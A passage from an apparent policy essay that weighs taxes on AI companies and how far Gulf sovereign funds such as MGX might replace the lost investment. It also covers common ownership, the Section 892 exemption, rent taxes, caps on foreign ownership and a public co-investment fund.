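Congress could remove most of the incentive to move abroad by taxing AI services sold to American customers, wherever the data center is. Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI* describes an international agreement that would similarly let the countries where customers live tax a quarter of the largest companies' profit above a 10 percent margin. That agreement has stalled, mainly over American objections. Taxes based on where customers live also make it less useful to shift profits on paper, which is easier than moving a data center. But they would raise prices for American users if labs passed them on.

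### How much a tax would slow AI

Some people want to tax AI partly to slow the competition between labs, because they think labs under less pressure will test their models more carefully. Gulf money that replaces the lost investment would defeat that purpose, but people who want the tax only for its revenue would welcome it.

The table is for a tax that removes $50 billion of private investment in a year. It uses the $670 billion from the biggest technology companies as the total without the tax, and $26 billion as the cost of a gigawatt. Delay is how much later spending reaches a given level if the tax lowers it by the same percentage every year. Spending otherwise grows 20.5 percent a year, the rate Lautz and colleagues assume for the investment affected by Warner's bill.

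| Share replaced | Extra sovereign money | Investment lost | Capacity lost | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0 | $50 billion | 1.9 GW | 5 months |
| 30% | $15 billion | $35 billion | 1.3 GW | 3.5 months |
| 100% | $50 billion | $0 | 0 | None |

To replace 30 percent of the lost investment, the Gulf funds would have to invest an extra $15 billion. That would more than double the roughly $13 billion a year they may now put into American AI and digital companies. To replace all of it, they would have to invest almost five times as much as they do now.

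Even if nobody replaced the money, spending would be delayed by only five months. The models themselves would probably be delayed by less, because labs with fewer chips would concentrate on their most promising work and look for methods that need less computing power. If spending grew faster, the delay would be shorter still. A tax would need to remove far more than $50 billion a year to slow AI by several years.

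The effect on competition also depends on which companies get the replacement money. Suppose the leading labs and their data centers lose $30 billion of the $50 billion, and smaller companies lose the other $20 billion. If the Gulf funds invest $15 billion, all of it in the leaders, those labs and data centers recover half their loss and the smaller companies recover nothing. There would be fewer challengers, but the labs closest to the frontier would slow down least. Someone who wants a tax for safety reasons might consider that the worst combination.

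### One investor in three rival labs

MGX owns shares in several competing labs. Economists call this common ownership, and some argue that it weakens competition. Suppose an investor owns 2 percent of each of two labs, and one lab cuts its prices, which raises its own value by $1 billion and lowers its rival's by $1.5 billion. The first lab's other owners gain, but this investor gains $20 million on one stake and loses $30 million on the other, so it would have preferred higher prices. The same reasoning applies to an expensive race to release a new model first.

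The best-known evidence on common ownership comes from airlines. Azar, Schmalz and Tecu (2018), in *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership*, estimated that ticket prices were 3 to 7 percent higher because large asset managers owned shares in competing airlines. Dennis, Gerardi and Schenone (2022), in *Common Ownership Does Not Have Anticompetitive Effects in the Airline Industry*, disputed this. They found that the link with prices came from airlines' market shares, which are part of the earlier paper's measure of common ownership, rather than from the ownership itself. The question is still open, and neither result is much evidence about AI labs, whose main expense is developing new products.

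A closer comparison comes from research on drug startups. In *Common Ownership and Innovation Efficiency*, Li, Liu and Taylor (2023) found that venture investors with shares in competing startups tended to withhold money from the one that was behind. MGX could do the same without a vote or a board seat by refusing to join a struggling lab's next funding round. At present the lab would find the money elsewhere, but if a tax had driven away many other investors, MGX's refusal could force the lab to slow down or sell itself to a competitor.

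MGX probably could not soften competition in any other way. It has few votes, and the founders, trustees and nonprofit that control the labs mostly have a stake in only one of them. MGX's stakes in the labs are probably also unequal. If the investor in the example owned 2 percent of the lab that cut its prices and 1 percent of the rival, it would gain $5 million overall and favor the cut.

Common ownership is also likely to grow without Gulf money, as index funds buy shares in Anthropic and SpaceX, and in OpenAI if it goes public. American asset managers may then have larger stakes in competing labs than MGX does. A tax that moved some of those shares to Abu Dhabi would partly replace one common owner with another.

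An owner may prefer a faster race if it also benefits when labs use more compute. MGX owns parts of data-center developers, which gain tenants when labs expand. If the price cut in the first example led both labs to rent more capacity and raised the value of the investor's data centers by $50 million, its $10 million loss would become a $40 million gain. Abu Dhabi also wants advanced chips and cheap, capable models for its own economy. Nvidia is in a similar position, since it owns shares in OpenAI and Anthropic but earns far more when both buy chips.

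LCRS Politica describes how Gulf resources could speed up the AI race, because once one developer uses cheap Gulf energy and capital, the others feel pressure to do the same. That seems a more realistic concern than MGX persuading three labs to slow down.

### Narrowing the exemption for foreign governments

If Congress wanted to tax AI investors without giving Gulf funds an advantage, it could narrow the Section 892 tax exemption for foreign governments. The exemption dates from 1917 and reflects an old view that one state should almost never subject another to its laws. The United States has since dropped that view for foreign states' commercial dealings. In *A Theory of Taxing Sovereign Wealth* (2009), the law professor Victor Fleischer argued for changing the exemption. He started from the principle of neutrality, under which a sovereign fund should pay the same tax as a private foreign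 corporation.

Taxing sovereign funds like private foreign investors would make little difference to their stakes in labs, because private foreigners don't normally pay US tax on gains from selling American shares. It would matter much more for data centers, which pay out more of their income. In the hurdle-rate model, a fund willing to accept 9 percent after company tax would need 12.9 percent if it had to pay the 30 percent dividend tax, compared with 12.5 percent for a taxable American investor. The fund would lose its advantage even with a strategic premium of one percentage point.

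If a separate tax on AI profits had already driven private investors out of data centers, ending the tax exemption for sovereign wealth funds would drive out some of the investors best able to replace them. That is the main drawback of ending it, but Congress could limit the damage by narrowing the exemption only for large stakes, where foreign influence is a bigger concern. Funds that lost the exemption might also switch from shares to loans, since private foreign lenders often owe no US tax on interest. They would then have less control of the data centers, which some supporters of the change might consider an improvement.

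### Taxing only economic rent

A company-level tax on pure economic rent avoids the whole problem of replacement, because it gives private investors no reason to leave.

The government can approximate such a tax by sharing the costs of an investment as well as the profit. At a rate of 30 percent, a lab that spends $100 million on chips gets $30 million back at once, and the government later takes 30 percent of the income. In *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?*, Avi-Yonah describes a similar idea from the economist Dean Baker, who compares the existing corporate tax to a partnership between the government and the company.

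Voters may not accept the government paying labs that lose money. If a lab has revenue of $20 billion and spends $25 billion, the government would owe it $1.5 billion, or 30 percent of its loss. Congress could instead let the lab deduct the loss, with interest, from profits in later years, but the lab would get nothing if it failed. Investors would then bear a larger share of losses than they keep of profits, so they would need a higher return before investing.

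A tax meant for economic rent can easily fall on ordinary investment returns instead. Windfall Trust proposes taxing rent by charging the most profitable companies higher rates, and gives the example of a lab that earns $100 billion and pays 30 percent or more. But if the lab's owners had invested $1 trillion and could have earned 10 percent elsewhere, none of the $100 billion would be rent. Windfall Trust acknowledges that companies might avoid the higher rates by splitting into smaller ones, or move their profits abroad.

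A pure rent tax would also raise revenue without slowing the labs. At a 30 percent rate, the government would take 30 percent of the profit from winning the AI race but pay 30 percent of the cost of competing, so the labs' incentive to race would stay the same.

### Capping what foreign states may own

Congress could also let private investors leave and limit how much foreign governments buy from them. It already limits foreigners to 25 percent of the voting shares in an American airline. A similar cap for AI might stop any one foreign state, counting all its funds together, from owning more than 10 percent of a frontier lab or a large data-center developer.

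A 10 percent cap would probably not affect any Gulf stake in a lab today. It would affect developers such as Aligned, where MGX was to become the largest shareholder. If a tax caused Aligned's private owners to sell, the cap would stop MGX from replacing them, and the company might build less.

A Gulf government's influence may not come from its shares. A state with 2 percent of a lab and a large share of its data centers could put more pressure on it than one with 15 percent and no data centers. A cap on shareholdings might even encourage funds to spend more at home, which would strengthen the kind of influence Brookings worries about. A limit on how much of its compute a lab may keep in one foreign country would address that influence more directly.

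### A public fund that invests alongside

Finally, the US government could replace some of the lost money itself. Suppose a tax raises $20 billion and drives away $50 billion of private investment. If a public fund used the $20 billion to buy new shares at the price other investors pay, it would replace 40 percent of the loss and leave less for Gulf funds to replace. Under Senator Sanders's bill, by contrast, the Treasury would receive half of each company's shares without paying for them. The government has recently bought stakes in other industries. Avi-Yonah notes that in May it announced $2 billion of investments in nine quantum-computing companies.

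A public fund would not produce a steady income for some time. Avi-Yonah points out that AI companies don't usually pay dividends, so the government would have to sell shares to raise cash and would eventually have none left. The fund would also undo much of the slowdown in AI development, a drawback for anyone who supported the tax for that reason.

The most serious objection to a public fund is that the government would regulate companies whose shares it wanted to rise. Mike Schmidt and Todd Fisher, who ran the government's semiconductor subsidy program, raised this concern about its stake in Intel, asking whether officials would set policy "as national stewards or as corporate shareholders". A public fund with shares in every leading lab would be a common owner, as MGX is, but it could also draw on the power of the US government. It might use that power to slow a dangerous race, or to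 protect the labs it owned from new competitors.

Avi-Yonah thinks these conflicts are manageable if Congress sets the rules, and would rather give the government a "golden share", a special share with control rights. This share could let the government veto a risky deal with a foreign investor without buying a large part of the company. But it provides no money to a lab, so it would not replace any investment lost to a tax.
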